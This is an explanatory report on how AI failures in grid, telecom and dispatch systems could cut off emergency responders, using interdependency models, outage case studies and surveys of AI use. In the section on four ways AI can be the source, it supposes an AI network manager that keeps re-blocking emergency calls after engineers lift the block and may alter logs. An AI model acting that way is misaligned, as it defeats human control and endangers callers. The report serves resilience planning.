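# Preparing for AI incidents that disable the infrastructure emergency responders depend on

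## What emergency responders depend on and how an AI failure can reach them

Police, fire and ambulance services do much of their work using infrastructure they do not own, including telephone networks, electricity, fuel and dispatch software. The companies and public bodies that run these systems are building artificial intelligence (AI) into them. Preparing for AI incidents in this infrastructure means planning for failures that create an emergency and also disable the tools needed to respond to it. Storms, cut cables and cyberattacks have posed the same problem for decades. AI adds failures that people may notice late or have trouble stopping.

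Responders are the emergency services, emergency managers (the officials who coordinate agencies in a crisis), and the utility and network crews who restore service. Dispatch centres answer emergency calls (to 911 in the United States, 112 in much of Europe, 000 in Australia) and send units. These agencies already worry about relying on networks run by others. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that SAFECOM, a public-safety communications group within the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote a white paper on the subject.

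### One emergency call

Mobiles account for over 85 per cent of emergency calls in Australia, according to the *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026), a consultation paper from the Triple Zero Custodian, the office that looks after the country's 000 service. A mobile phone needs a mast in range, and the mast needs electricity and a working link to the rest of the carrier's network. If the caller's own carrier has no coverage, the phone can connect through another carrier's network, which usually takes less than a minute, according to *How Triple Zero works*, a guide by Telstra, the company that answers Australia's emergency calls. If no mobile network is in range and Wi-Fi calling is unavailable, the call fails.

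Next the call has to reach the right people. In Australia a Telstra operator asks which service the caller wants and stays on the line until the ambulance service picks up, which takes about 46 seconds on average. American calls normally go straight to a local dispatch centre, but sometimes to the wrong one. CRESA, the centre for Clark County in Washington State, warns in *What Happens When You Call 911* that a mast across the river in Portland may pick up a call and send it to a different centre first.

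A single emergency call can pass through several companies' equipment. The Triple Zero Custodian says older networks carried calls along a fairly predictable path, so engineers could find faults more easily. Newer networks break a call into packets of data, as the internet does, and their faults can be harder to trace. A software update, on the phone or in the network, can now determine whether an emergency call connects.

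At the dispatch centre, a call taker asks for the location first, because the position the phone transmits is not always reliable. The call taker then asks structured medical questions. At CRESA, a dispatcher works in parallel, following the call in computer-aided dispatch software, which logs each incident and assigns units to it. An ambulance is often moving while the caller is talking, but she still needs the line to stay open because the call taker is telling her how to do chest compressions.

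The dispatcher chooses an ambulance using automatic vehicle location, which shows where each one is. The crew gets the address and notes on a data terminal, a screen in the cab, and updates by radio. *Over-reliant and underprepared* (Connor, Crooks and Shandler, 2026), an interview study of how American first responders would cope without their technology, points out that dispatch software, vehicle location and data terminals all send their information over existing telecommunication networks. Dispatchers may therefore think they have several channels to their crews when they have only one. Voice radio often has its own masts, though the links between them may run through a carrier's cables.

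Communication masts and dispatch centres need electricity. They usually have batteries or generators as backup, but generators need fuel, as do ambulances, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. Hospitals need power, working equipment and a way to receive the patient's details. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians and divided the job into ten stages, from the dispatch call to the paperwork afterwards. Information passes between people or machines at most of these stages.

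### A crew restoring power

Now suppose that the whole street has lost power. Operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves, shows engineers in the utility's control room that a breaker has opened. Outage software compares customers' reports with signals from electricity meters to estimate where the fault is. A crew then needs a fuelled truck, a network map, spare parts and a way to talk to the control room. For safety, the crew and the control room have to agree that a line is dead before anyone touches it.

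Repair crews need the phone network to restore power, and the phone network needs power. This mutual dependence between two infrastructures is called an interdependency. If the phone masts' batteries run out before crews finish the repair, the repair slows down.

That sequence would also be a cascading failure, in which a failure in one infrastructure causes a failure in another. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, such as one AI model or one cloud provider. The two can look similar from outside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisational harm, draws the same distinction and cautions that services failing at the same time do not by themselves prove a cascade. To restore service after a cascade, crews can work back to the first fault. After a common-cause failure, they have to repair or replace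 the shared component, because fixing one affected system does not restore the others.

### Four ways an AI system can be the source

Some dispatch centres already use AI, mostly for peripheral tasks. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42 per cent of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating it. The 740 professionals who responded favoured starting with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate reports of car crashes when no human call taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software detects keywords in calls and alerts supervisors to critical ones, according to CISA's (2025) overview of AI in emergency communications.

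Any of these systems may stop working. Oakland, California, had such an outage in October 2026, with no reported AI involvement. At about 8:30 on a Wednesday evening, the police dispatch software froze and showed an error message, and calls stopped arriving. About 75 minutes later, calls began going to the county sheriff's dispatchers instead, according to Barmann (2026) in *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons*. Oakland's dispatchers moved to the fire service's and sheriff's centres, and police answered only Priority One calls. By the next evening, the dispatch software and internet were back but phone service was still affected, Russell and Kirkwood (2026) reported in *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down*.

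KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* (2026) reports that damage to fibre-optic and copper lines caused what dispatchers saw as a software fault. Police investigated the damage as a possible crime. Dispatchers probably wouldn't know why an AI system had stopped either, because a frozen screen looks the same whatever froze it. But they would know at once that something had failed, and they could start working around it.

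A silent failure, in which a system keeps running but gives wrong outputs that nobody has noticed, gives responders no warning. Suppose speech-recognition software fills in a caller's address and records Mill Road as Mill Lane. The ambulance leaves promptly and the map shows it arriving, but the crew is at the wrong house. Or suppose software that screens for duplicate calls treats a second crash as a repeat report of the first. Nobody goes to the second crash, and the only sign of the error is another call, if someone there can make one.

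During a partial failure on 1 March 2024, Telstra's operators received 494 emergency calls over 90 minutes without the caller's number, as Elkington (2024) described in *Triple Zero issue*. The company blamed a software fault. Because the numbers were missing rather than wrong, operators could see the problem, whereas a plausible wrong number would have looked fine. According to Telstra's *Our Triple Zero outage*, the company afterwards changed how it keeps track of the emergency services' phone numbers, which operators need to transfer calls by hand.

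Errors of this kind can stay hidden for some time. People who monitor an automated system detect its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves, according to research that Hou and colleagues cite. Crews are also used to bad information. Nineteen of the 25 clinicians in that study treated distorted details from dispatch as normal, and one had often arrived at calls for "abdominal pain" to find cardiac arrests. A crew that encounters an AI system's mistake may well blame a panicked caller. Once somebody finds the fault, staff still have to work out when it began and review every call since.

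An AI system that has permission to act can also do damage directly. A network operator can let software reroute traffic, a utility can let it open breakers, and a dispatch centre could let it reassign ambulances. In the kitchen example, a program that manages the mobile network might mistake a burst of emergency calls for an attack and block them, then block them again each time an engineer lifts the restriction. The wife would get a dead line, and engineers would see changes that nobody had ordered. If the engineers cannot stop the program, this is a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control.

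Restarting the software usually fixes a crash, but if an AI system is causing harm, a restart may only let the harm resume. Engineers may also be unable to trust their displays and logs if the AI system can write to them. For a power line crew, the worst case is a dead line becoming live again, which is one reason crews lock switches by hand and earth the conductors. It is unclear how well operators could regain control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure, lists as research questions who holds control under stress and how far operators can override an AI system during an incident. The case for preparing for such failures rests more on reasoning than on recorded emergencies.

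Finally, people may switch off an AI system as a precaution. A supplier might find a dangerous flaw in it, or an engineer might suspect that its outputs are wrong. The dispatcher then suddenly loses a service that seemed to be working, at a time someone else chose.

Infrastructure operators have made such choices without AI. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Preparedness and Response for Equipment and Infrastructure Failure* describes how a Colorado utility cut power to several counties outside the fire area in December 2021, when the Marshall fire threatened its equipment. A hospital in Alamosa expected a two-hour outage, the length its emergency plan covered, but the power was out for four and a half hours. The generators worked and no patient was harmed, but the steam pumps and food coolers had problems. The report also describes a Michigan hospital that shut down its own online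 system during a cyberattack in 2022. Staff moved smoothly to working offline, partly because they had been through digital interruptions before. These are two short case studies, but the Colorado one shows that a planned shutdown can last longer than the people who depend on the service have prepared for.

A precautionary shutdown is hard partly because somebody has to take responsibility for a definite loss of service to avoid a harm that may never come. Pseftis raises a similar problem with police chiefs and sheriffs in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*. Phones and radios may still work while the dispatch software is gone, and commanders need to know what must keep running and who can order it. Nobody can promise when the service will return, since that depends on an investigation as well as a repair. A supplier that withdraws a model may also cut off every centre that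 uses it on the same day. Oakland could transfer its calls to the county because the county's centre still worked. The transfer would have helped much less if both centres had depended on the same withdrawn model.

### Working without the system

Manual fallback means doing by hand, with paper, voice or local switches, what a computer normally does. For the man in the kitchen, the call taker writes the address on a card and passes it to the dispatcher, who radios the ambulance that is probably nearest. Ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, has forced American dispatch centres to work this way, according to a homeland security bulletin that Good Morning America reported. Connor and colleagues expect dispatch by pen and paper to take longer. CISA's *Considerations for Cyber Disruptions in an Evolving 911 Environment* lists call backlogs as another likely effect and mentions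 moving operations to another centre as an alternative.

Isolation means disconnecting a system from other networks while it keeps delivering its service. For example, a dispatch centre might cut the link to an outside AI transcription service and keep its own call log and map running while the call taker types the address.

Degraded mode is planned operation at reduced service, with priorities fixed beforehand. It involves rules like Oakland's restriction to Priority One calls, under which someone in cardiac arrest still gets an ambulance while a caller with a sprained ankle waits.

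Many agencies also keep a PACE plan, a ranked list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency ways to communicate. Between dispatcher and ambulance, the list might run from data terminal to radio, then mobile phone, then satellite phone. Some of these may share a carrier, which is worth checking. All of these measures also depend on someone deciding that the normal system has failed, and nobody has a reason to decide that if it fails silently.

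### What kinds of evidence exist

Modellers simulate how a fault spreads between networks. Journalists and researchers record AI deployments and mishaps, and regulators investigate large telephone outages. Medical researchers compare care before and during computer failures, and other researchers run experiments on people working by hand. Other sources include interviews with responders, reports on exercises, engineering guidance and field experience on disconnecting equipment, and official plans and laws.

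Most of this evidence concerns failures that AI did not cause, such as cut cables, faulty updates, ransomware and storms. Planners have typically worked through problems like the lost communications lines and overloaded networks in CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Cyber Risk Assessment* (2023). Findings about delay should carry over fairly well to AI failures, because a dispatcher without a screen faces much the same work whatever the cause. Findings about noticing a failure, or about when to trust a system again, carry over less well, because an AI system can produce plausible wrong addresses and may be harder to test after a repair than a cable.

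## Models of how failures spread between infrastructures

Engineers were modelling how failures spread between infrastructures long before operators put today's AI into power grids and phone networks. Planners can still use these models to estimate how much of a dispatch centre's function would survive if an AI system cut off its phone lines, electricity or both.

### Kinds of dependency and kinds of failure

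Much of this work starts from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), which sorts dependencies between infrastructures into four classes.

A physical dependency exists when one infrastructure needs something material that another supplies. For example, a power station may need coal delivered by a railway, which in turn needs the station's electricity. A cyber dependency exists when an infrastructure needs information sent over a communications network, as a power grid does when its operators control it by computer.

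Two infrastructures have a geographic dependency if one local event can damage both. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a bridge that carries a power line and a fibre-optic cable. Neither relies on the other, but a fire on the bridge could cut both. The remaining dependencies are called logical, and they usually arise from human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the roads fill up. During a power cut, people may ring the emergency number to ask when the lights will come back, which makes the dispatch centre busier even though all its equipment works.

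The four classes of dependency overlap. A hospital, for example, has all four at once, and Penn State World Campus builds a course on health care infrastructure around them.

Besides cascading and common-cause failures, the scheme includes escalating failures. In *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (2016), Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues explain that an escalating failure occurs when a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an independent disruption in another, usually by making it more severe or slower to repair. Suppose a storm brings down power lines on the same night that an unrelated fault in an AI system disrupts the utility's phones. The AI fault would have gone almost unnoticed in calm weather, but during the storm it makes the blackout last longer.

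Power engineers use "cascading failure" more narrowly, to mean a chain of component failures inside the grid, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). The term often has that meaning in blackout reports.

### Where a shared AI model fits

If a power company and a phone company both buy fault-diagnosis software built on the same AI model, each has a cyber dependency on the model, because its engineers act on information that the model produces. The companies' relationship to each other is more like that of a power line and a cable on the same bridge. Neither needs the other's copy of the software, but one bad update could damage both, and a map of pipes and cables would not show the connection.

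*SoK* uses the term common-mode exposure for operators' reliance on shared components. Besides the AI model itself, operators may share a software library, a collection of reference documents or an update channel. Two companies with different AI products can therefore still have a component in common, and they may well not know it. Stergiopoulos and colleagues point out that infrastructure owners normally assess risk one organisation at a time, and may not know about threats that reach them through others.

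*SoK* argues that the four classes do not fully capture how AI couples systems. For example, if someone manipulates an AI forecast of electricity demand, the grid operator may schedule the wrong amount of generation, and protective equipment may then react and spread the disturbance. The cyber class arguably covers this case, since bad information causes the damage, but it does not account for speed. Physical failures tend to spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, whereas automated decisions can follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in. The evidence for this is thin, as only 23 of the survey's 226 sources bear on how AI-related failures spread between systems.

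AI can also create circular dependencies between infrastructures. AI models run in data centres that need a great deal of electricity, and their outputs travel over telecommunications networks. If the grid operator uses AI to forecast demand and the network operator uses it to route traffic, the AI service, the grid and the network each depend on the other two. A grid fault could then cut off the AI service, leaving engineers without software they normally use to deal with grid faults.

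Data centres have backup generators, and the loop matters only to the extent that operators rely on the AI. Losing the AI has little effect if a forecaster can go back to last year's spreadsheet, but a much larger one if the company has since let go of everyone who understood it.

### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, put numbers on such dependencies. They borrowed a method from the economist Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel Prize for modelling how industries use each other's output. Their equation has the same form as Leontief's:

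x = Ax + c

Here x lists each infrastructure's "inoperability", the share of its function that it has lost, from 0 (normal) to 1 (complete failure). The direct damage from outside is c, and each coefficient in the table A gives how much one infrastructure loses if another fails completely. The equation adds the direct damage to the losses that infrastructures pass on to each other.

Take a region with three infrastructures: power, telecom and dispatch. The coefficients that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Power loses 0.2 of its function per unit of telecom lost, because control rooms cannot see or steer all their equipment. Telecom loses 0.4 per unit of power lost, because batteries and generators cover only some of its sites. Dispatch loses 0.3 per unit of power and 0.6 per unit of telecom. In full:

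- telecom loss = 0.4 × power loss + direct damage to telecom
- power loss = 0.2 × telecom loss + direct damage to power
- dispatch loss = 0.3 × power loss + 0.6 × telecom loss

Now an AI system that manages the phone network fails and removes half of telecom. Dispatch loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and power loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The power loss reduces dispatch by another 0.03 and telecom by another 0.04. The extra telecom loss then reduces dispatch and power again, and so on. Each round of losses is 0.08 times the size of the one before, so the totals soon settle, with dispatch losing about 0.36.

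If the same AI product also removes half of power, dispatch loses about 0.65. Direct damage accounts for 0.45 of that, and the rest comes from power and telecom losses making each other worse. A manual fallback at the centre, such as paper cards and a radio system with its own generators, might halve its two coefficients to 0.15 and 0.3. Its loss would then fall to about 0.33.

| Situation | Telecom loss | Power loss | Dispatch loss |
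|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure removes half of telecom | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Same AI product also removes half of power | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Both removed, dispatch has a fallback | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

In this example, the fallback protects the dispatch centre slightly better than using different AI products at the two companies would (a loss of 0.33 against 0.36). That is useful because a centre can buy radios and train its staff but usually has no say over the power company's software. With both protections, the loss would be 0.18.

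The same equations can model the loop between AI, power and telecom, with the AI service as a fourth infrastructure that loses 0.5 per unit of power or telecom lost. When a cut cable removes half of telecom, dispatch loses 0.36 if power and telecom do not rely on AI. If they each lose 0.1 per unit of AI lost, dispatch loses 0.41, and if they each lose 0.3, it loses 0.58. The cut cable does more harm because the power and telecom companies rely on AI for their own work, even though no AI system has malfunctioned.

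Haimes and Jiang's own example covered power, transport, health and commerce. *P-Graph Approach to Allocation of Inoperability in Urban Infrastructure Systems* (Tan, Aviso and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a storm that directly removes a fifth of transport. If the power system has 10 per cent spare capacity and uses it, health services lose about 33 per cent of their function, even though the storm does not hit any hospitals. Without the spare capacity, the same equations give a loss of 53 per cent. Reserves in one infrastructure can thus protect another, which is an argument for asking utilities as well as dispatch centres to prepare.

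In the four-sector example, if the storm removed half of transport, health services would lose 133% of their function, which is impossible. The equation is linear, so twice the damage always causes twice the loss. This is a reasonable approximation for small shocks. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) lists linearity as a limitation, along with the model being static and not allowing for substitutes.

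Linearity matters a lot for common-cause failures. In the three-infrastructure example, dispatch loses 0.36 when only telecom is halved, 0.29 when only power is halved, and exactly the sum, 0.65, when both are. Given those coefficients, 0.65 is more likely too low than too high. A centre without phone lines can send its staff to a neighbouring centre, and a centre without mains electricity can keep taking calls on its generator. If the whole region has lost both, the neighbouring centre may be in the same position.

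The coefficients are also hard to obtain. For national economies, analysts calculate them from government statistics on what industries buy from each other. This method suits a steelworks better than a dispatch centre, which spends little on its phone lines but can hardly function without them. Haimes describes the effects in his three case studies as potentially large but financial, "as opposed to life or death". Experts can estimate coefficients instead, but they have little experience of dependence on an AI product, which may have been in use for only a few months.

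### Networks that collapse together

In the inoperability model, damage grows in proportion to the shock. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues found that two networks that depend on each other can instead collapse all at once.

One model has two networks of points joined by links, such as power stations joined by lines and communication nodes joined by cables. Each point and its partner in the other network depend on each other. A point works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some points at random makes their partners fail too. Each loss may cut off other points, which then fail and take their own partners with them. The damage passes back and forth until no more points fail.

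For the simplest case, in which links join points at random, the result fits on one line. Let k be the average number of links per point, p the share of points that survive the initial damage, and P the share still working at the end. For a single network:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The bracket is the probability that a point has at least one link to the main body. For two interdependent networks, a point and its partner must both have such a link, so the bracket is squared:

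P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

As random damage increases, a single network shrinks smoothly and loses its main body only when p, the fraction of points remaining, falls to 1/k, where k is the average number of links per point. A pair of interdependent networks fails much sooner, when p falls to about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per point, a single network fails when 75 per cent of its points have been removed, and the pair fails at 39 per cent.

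The pair also fails abruptly. Just before the threshold, about 31 per cent of its points still work, and with slightly more damage none do. A single network with the same damage would still have 54 per cent working. An operator who had seen more than half the pair's points still running after a loss of 30 per cent would have no reason to expect a loss of 40 per cent to disable them all.

A single network with a few very well-connected points, or hubs, normally withstands random damage well, but hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to it. As Wikipedia's *Interdependent networks* explains, a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected partner in the other, and losing that partner removes the hub along with all its links. For example, a regional control centre might depend on a single small telephone exchange.

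All of this assumes that a point fails as soon as its partner does, but real equipment is often less fragile. In 2004 a flood disabled a major telecommunications site in Rome. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list the effect on the city's power distributor as a loss of remote monitoring and control, which is serious but much less severe than a blackout.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence*, simulated a more realistic power grid, in which a failed line's power shifts onto other lines that may then overload and switch off. A communication network lets a control system intervene before the failures spread. In all but the most extreme version of their model, more coupling between power and communications made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simpler network model had predicted. They concluded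 that connecting two networks can help if each does something useful for the other and failures have few ways to cross between them.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what a substation does when it loses contact with its controller. That is also the main thing to find out about any AI system in a grid. If a breaker stays in its last position and staff can work it by hand, the grid resembles the one in Korkali and colleagues' simulations, and fast AI control probably makes blackouts less likely. If equipment needs constant instructions, the grid is closer to Buldyrev and colleagues' networks.

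If an AI controller stays connected but sends bad instructions, however, the link that would have helped the grid recover carries the fault to it. *SoK* also describes a case in which several AI protection systems react to one another and amplify a disturbance that each was supposed to dampen.

Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, observe that connections between regions typically dampen disruptions, because other places have spare capacity. After hurricanes Katrina and Rita, refineries that relied less on oil from the Gulf of Mexico had an easier time getting crude. Dispatch centres that can take each other's calls get the same benefit, unless they rely on the same AI product.

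### How far real failures travel

*Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, van Eeten and colleagues, 2009) compares such models with a database of more than 2,000 serious infrastructure incidents reported in the news. Fewer sectors set off cascades than many dependency models suggested, and cascades involving mutual dependence hardly appeared in the reports.

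Stergiopoulos and colleagues, summarising findings from this kind of data, say that cascades between infrastructures happen more often than expected but rarely extend four or five steps from the first failure. Most start in energy or in information and communications technology, and they tend to spread across several sectors at once.

The short chains are plausible because a failure is less likely to get all the way through a longer chain. Stergiopoulos and colleagues calculate this likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that each link passes the failure on. If each link has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, a failure has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through four links.

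Short chains of failure can still reach a dispatch centre, because it depends directly on telecom and power. But they make its planning easier, since a centre that checks its direct suppliers and their suppliers has probably covered most of the routes by which a cascade would arrive. For AI, this means asking the phone and power companies which AI products they use and what happens when those products fail. Mapping the whole regional economy would add little.

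The findings carry over less well to common-cause failures. A faulty update to a shared AI model can reach ten operators in one step each, so short cascades in the past don't imply that few operators would be affected. News reports also have gaps, because journalists notice blackouts and dead phones but may miss a repair that took twice as long as it should have or an error that nobody traced to its source.

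### Restoration deadlock

Power crews and the phone network depend on each other, which can slow repairs or leave each side waiting for the other, a situation called restoration deadlock. The basic inoperability equation cannot represent deadlock because, in the equation, all other losses vanish once crews repair the original damage and c returns to zero.

A model needs to show how effects grow over time. Stergiopoulos and colleagues let the effect of each dependency grow slowly, steadily or rapidly, over periods from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. For a dependency that reaches the worst score on their scale, 9, after 24 hours, the score after three hours is about 3.7 if the effect grows slowly, 5.4 if steadily and 6.1 if rapidly. A phone mast with a good battery would follow the slow curve, while a dispatch centre that has lost its software would probably follow the rapid one. Dynamic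 versions of the inoperability model also include recovery over time, and *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) allows for infrastructures that are partly working, with power and water networks as its case study.

In a hypothetical power cut, phone masts have batteries for eight hours, and the repair takes six hours with working phones and twice as long without them. A crew that starts at once finishes two hours before the batteries run out. If an AI system puts the fault in the wrong place and the crew spends its first four hours at the wrong substation, the batteries run out when the repair is two-thirds done, and the last two hours of work take four. Power comes back after 12 hours instead of six, so a four-hour mistake causes a six-hour delay.

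That is only a slowdown. In a full deadlock, the crew cannot proceed without the control room, perhaps because nobody can confirm that a line is dead, and the masts cannot restart until the line is live. Waiting does not help, so someone has to bring in something from outside the loop, such as a generator for the mast, a satellite phone, or an engineer who drives to the other end of the line with a radio.

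AI may add more dependencies to the loop. The supplier's engineers might need a network connection to reach a faulty AI system, and that system might manage the network. If the utility relies on an AI service in a distant data centre to plan repairs, the crew also needs that connection to find out where to go.

Repairs can do damage too. In the Rome flood, water stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Engineers then had to shut down the cooling plant to repair it, and several telecommunications devices overheated. It is hard to say how often anything like a full deadlock has occurred. Mutual cascades are scarce in Luiijf, van Eeten and colleagues' data, which suggests that deadlock is rare, or at least that crews usually find a way out before it becomes news.

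### What the models leave out

None of these models handles silent failure well. Suppose AI software at a dispatch centre gets one address in ten wrong, but the centre still answers every call and sends every ambulance on time. Haimes defines inoperability as the share of planned production that does not happen, so the centre's inoperability would be zero. The network models treat each point as either working or not working, so they would count this centre as working.

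An analyst could treat the wrong addresses as lost function and enter 0.1, but only after someone had noticed and counted the errors, by which time the failure would no longer be silent. In discussing control systems, Haimes and colleagues write that an attacker who alters measurements but keeps them within the normal range is hard to detect, and that risk analysis needs to cover the spread of data that looks harmless. The same applies when an AI system produces the bad data by accident.

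A working connection can also harm dispatch when an AI system fails silently. If the system is sending out wrong information, every system that receives it may act on it, and cutting the link helps. In the inoperability model, dispatch suffers when a link to another infrastructure fails, so a planner who used the models alone to rank connections by importance would protect the link that staff might need to cut.

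According to Haimes and colleagues, the basic inoperability model averages its estimates over a region and gives no detail on recovery. A dispatch loss of 0.36 could mean that every centre in the region misses about a third of its work, or that about a third of the centres are completely down while the others work normally. The difference matters to patients whose local centre is down, and a plan that moves calls between centres works only in the second case.

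The models also keep their coefficients fixed, so they take little account of the substitutes people find. After the Olympic Pipeline ruptured in Washington State in 1999, tanker trucks and barges carried petrol during a shutdown of more than a year. Dispatchers improvise too, for example by sending a runner to the fire station next door or asking a taxi firm to relay messages. Each substitute lowers a coefficient during the emergency, so the models can overstate the harm.

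People can also make a failure worse by flooding the emergency number with questions or all driving to the one filling station that still has power. Rinaldi and colleagues class these as logical dependencies, the type modellers have made least progress with. *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes how to quantify them as under-explored. The fallback in the worked example involves a similar unknown, because whether paper cards halve a centre's losses depends on how many calls its staff can handle by hand. Somebody has to watch them do it to find out.

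## AI in infrastructure today and the failures on record

How badly an AI failure would hurt responders depends a good deal on what operators let the AI do. Some systems make forecasts, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. Others advise an operator, who then decides. A few act on their own, by adjusting equipment, answering a call or driving a car. If a forecasting system crashes, staff can often get the information elsewhere, but a system that acts on its own may do damage before anyone checks it.

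### AI uses by level of control

Engineers often describe an industrial site using the Purdue model, a set of levels that runs from sensors and valves at the bottom to office computers at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine security agencies from seven countries, uses the model to show where AI fits into operational technology. The examples below come from that document, and this report adds the last column, which sorts them by how much the AI decides.

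| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Devices supply data for training models | None, or spotting unusual readings |
| 1 | Controllers that run one process automatically | Small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state | Can act |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert operators | Advises |
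| 3 | Systems for running a whole site | Predictions of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators | Forecasts and advises |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work, threat detection | Mostly advises, but agents can act |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The most versatile and least predictable AI therefore tends to be furthest from the physical equipment. The agencies want to keep language models out of safety decisions because they can make up plausible readings. They also recommend failsafes that return control of a process to older automation or to people.

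The levels are less distinct than the table suggests. Vendors now build AI into control devices, including models that predict changes in the grid's frequency, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. A utility that replaces a worn-out controller may therefore also acquire an AI system and a new dependence on the telecommunications network. AI in the office can also affect work in the field. If a level 4 agent schedules maintenance, its mistakes can affect which equipment is out of service during a storm.

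A forecasting model can cause harm even if it controls no equipment. In the agencies' fictional example, AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is replacing equipment too early. For a dispatch centre with a backup generator, it is worse if the model wrongly predicts that the generator is healthy, because technicians may skip a visit and the generator may then fail to start in a blackout. Such errors could plausibly develop unnoticed through drift, as conditions move away from the data the model was trained on.

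### Grids, telecommunications and transport

The agencies' table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it gives little evidence of how common any of them is. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to replace some human labour, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They are describing a trend, and a county emergency manager could not tell from it whether the local utility uses AI to forecast, advise or act.

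A 2024 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that infrastructure operators have relied for years on commercial security products that use AI to detect malicious activity. Newer uses include customer chatbots, speeding up programming and agents that carry out tasks. In telecommunications, the security products may matter most to responders. CISA and its partners say autonomous network defence is found at the top Purdue levels, and software that blocks traffic on its own could block emergency calls by mistake.

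CSET also found that money and staff strongly affect which operators can adopt AI and manage its risks. A large carrier may have a team that tests models, while a small rural utility may get AI built into products it buys and have nobody who can examine them. A count of formal AI projects would leave out the utility.

Pendleton and colleagues list real-time supply chain analysis, which mostly means forecasting, among AI's visible benefits. Responders rely on supply chains to deliver fuel for generators and ambulances. Robotaxis, by contrast, operate without a driver. Waymo, the largest case recorded here, carries passengers on tens of thousands of trips a day in California. In August 2026, state regulators approved its expansion into more of Northern and Southern California.

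Robotaxis are also unusually well documented, because California requires companies to report how often their vehicles get stuck. The state defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Utilities and phone companies would need a similar definition for failures of their own AI before anyone could compare their records.

### Dispatch centres

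The survey that Carey reported is the broadest evidence on AI in dispatch, but its figure of 42 per cent combines centres that use AI with others that are only trying or considering it. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on actual use among those surveyed. The respondents were individual professionals, who may not represent all centres. They broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers.

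Many emergency call centres are short of staff and receive large numbers of non-emergency calls, and some now use AI to handle those calls (Iowa Public Radio, *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers*, 2026). Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned to introduce AI for non-emergency calls in phases, with support for several languages (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

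Transcription and translation tools give information to a human call taker. Software that answers non-emergency calls takes action itself, even when the call seems routine, because it has to detect when the caller turns out to need an ambulance. The duplicate-call screening in New Orleans that TechSpot described also takes action itself, and it operates when nobody is free to check it.

Using AI for routine calls also creates a dependency that grows slowly. Suppose AI handles 40 of the 100 calls a centre receives each hour, and the centre leaves vacancies unfilled because its remaining staff can manage the other 60. If the AI stops, the staff face two-thirds more calls than they are used to, and people with emergencies wait longer even though the AI handled only routine calls.

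Emergency managers seem to be further behind. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a US government-funded study of emergency operations centres, where officials coordinate disaster response, treats AI largely as an opportunity. After three exercises with practitioners in 2025, the researchers concluded that poor information sharing between agencies was a central problem, and they proposed AI agents that combine data from many systems. The study is a year old, and some centres will have progressed since. If such agents spread, a bad data feed could give every agency the same false information.

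### Sorting failures by cause

News reports often apply the term "AI" to outages with quite different causes. In some, an AI system fails. In others, the failure is in ordinary automation, which follows rules that programmers wrote and contains no model trained on data. In still others, AI is involved but does not fail, as when it finds a security flaw and engineers cause an outage while fixing it.

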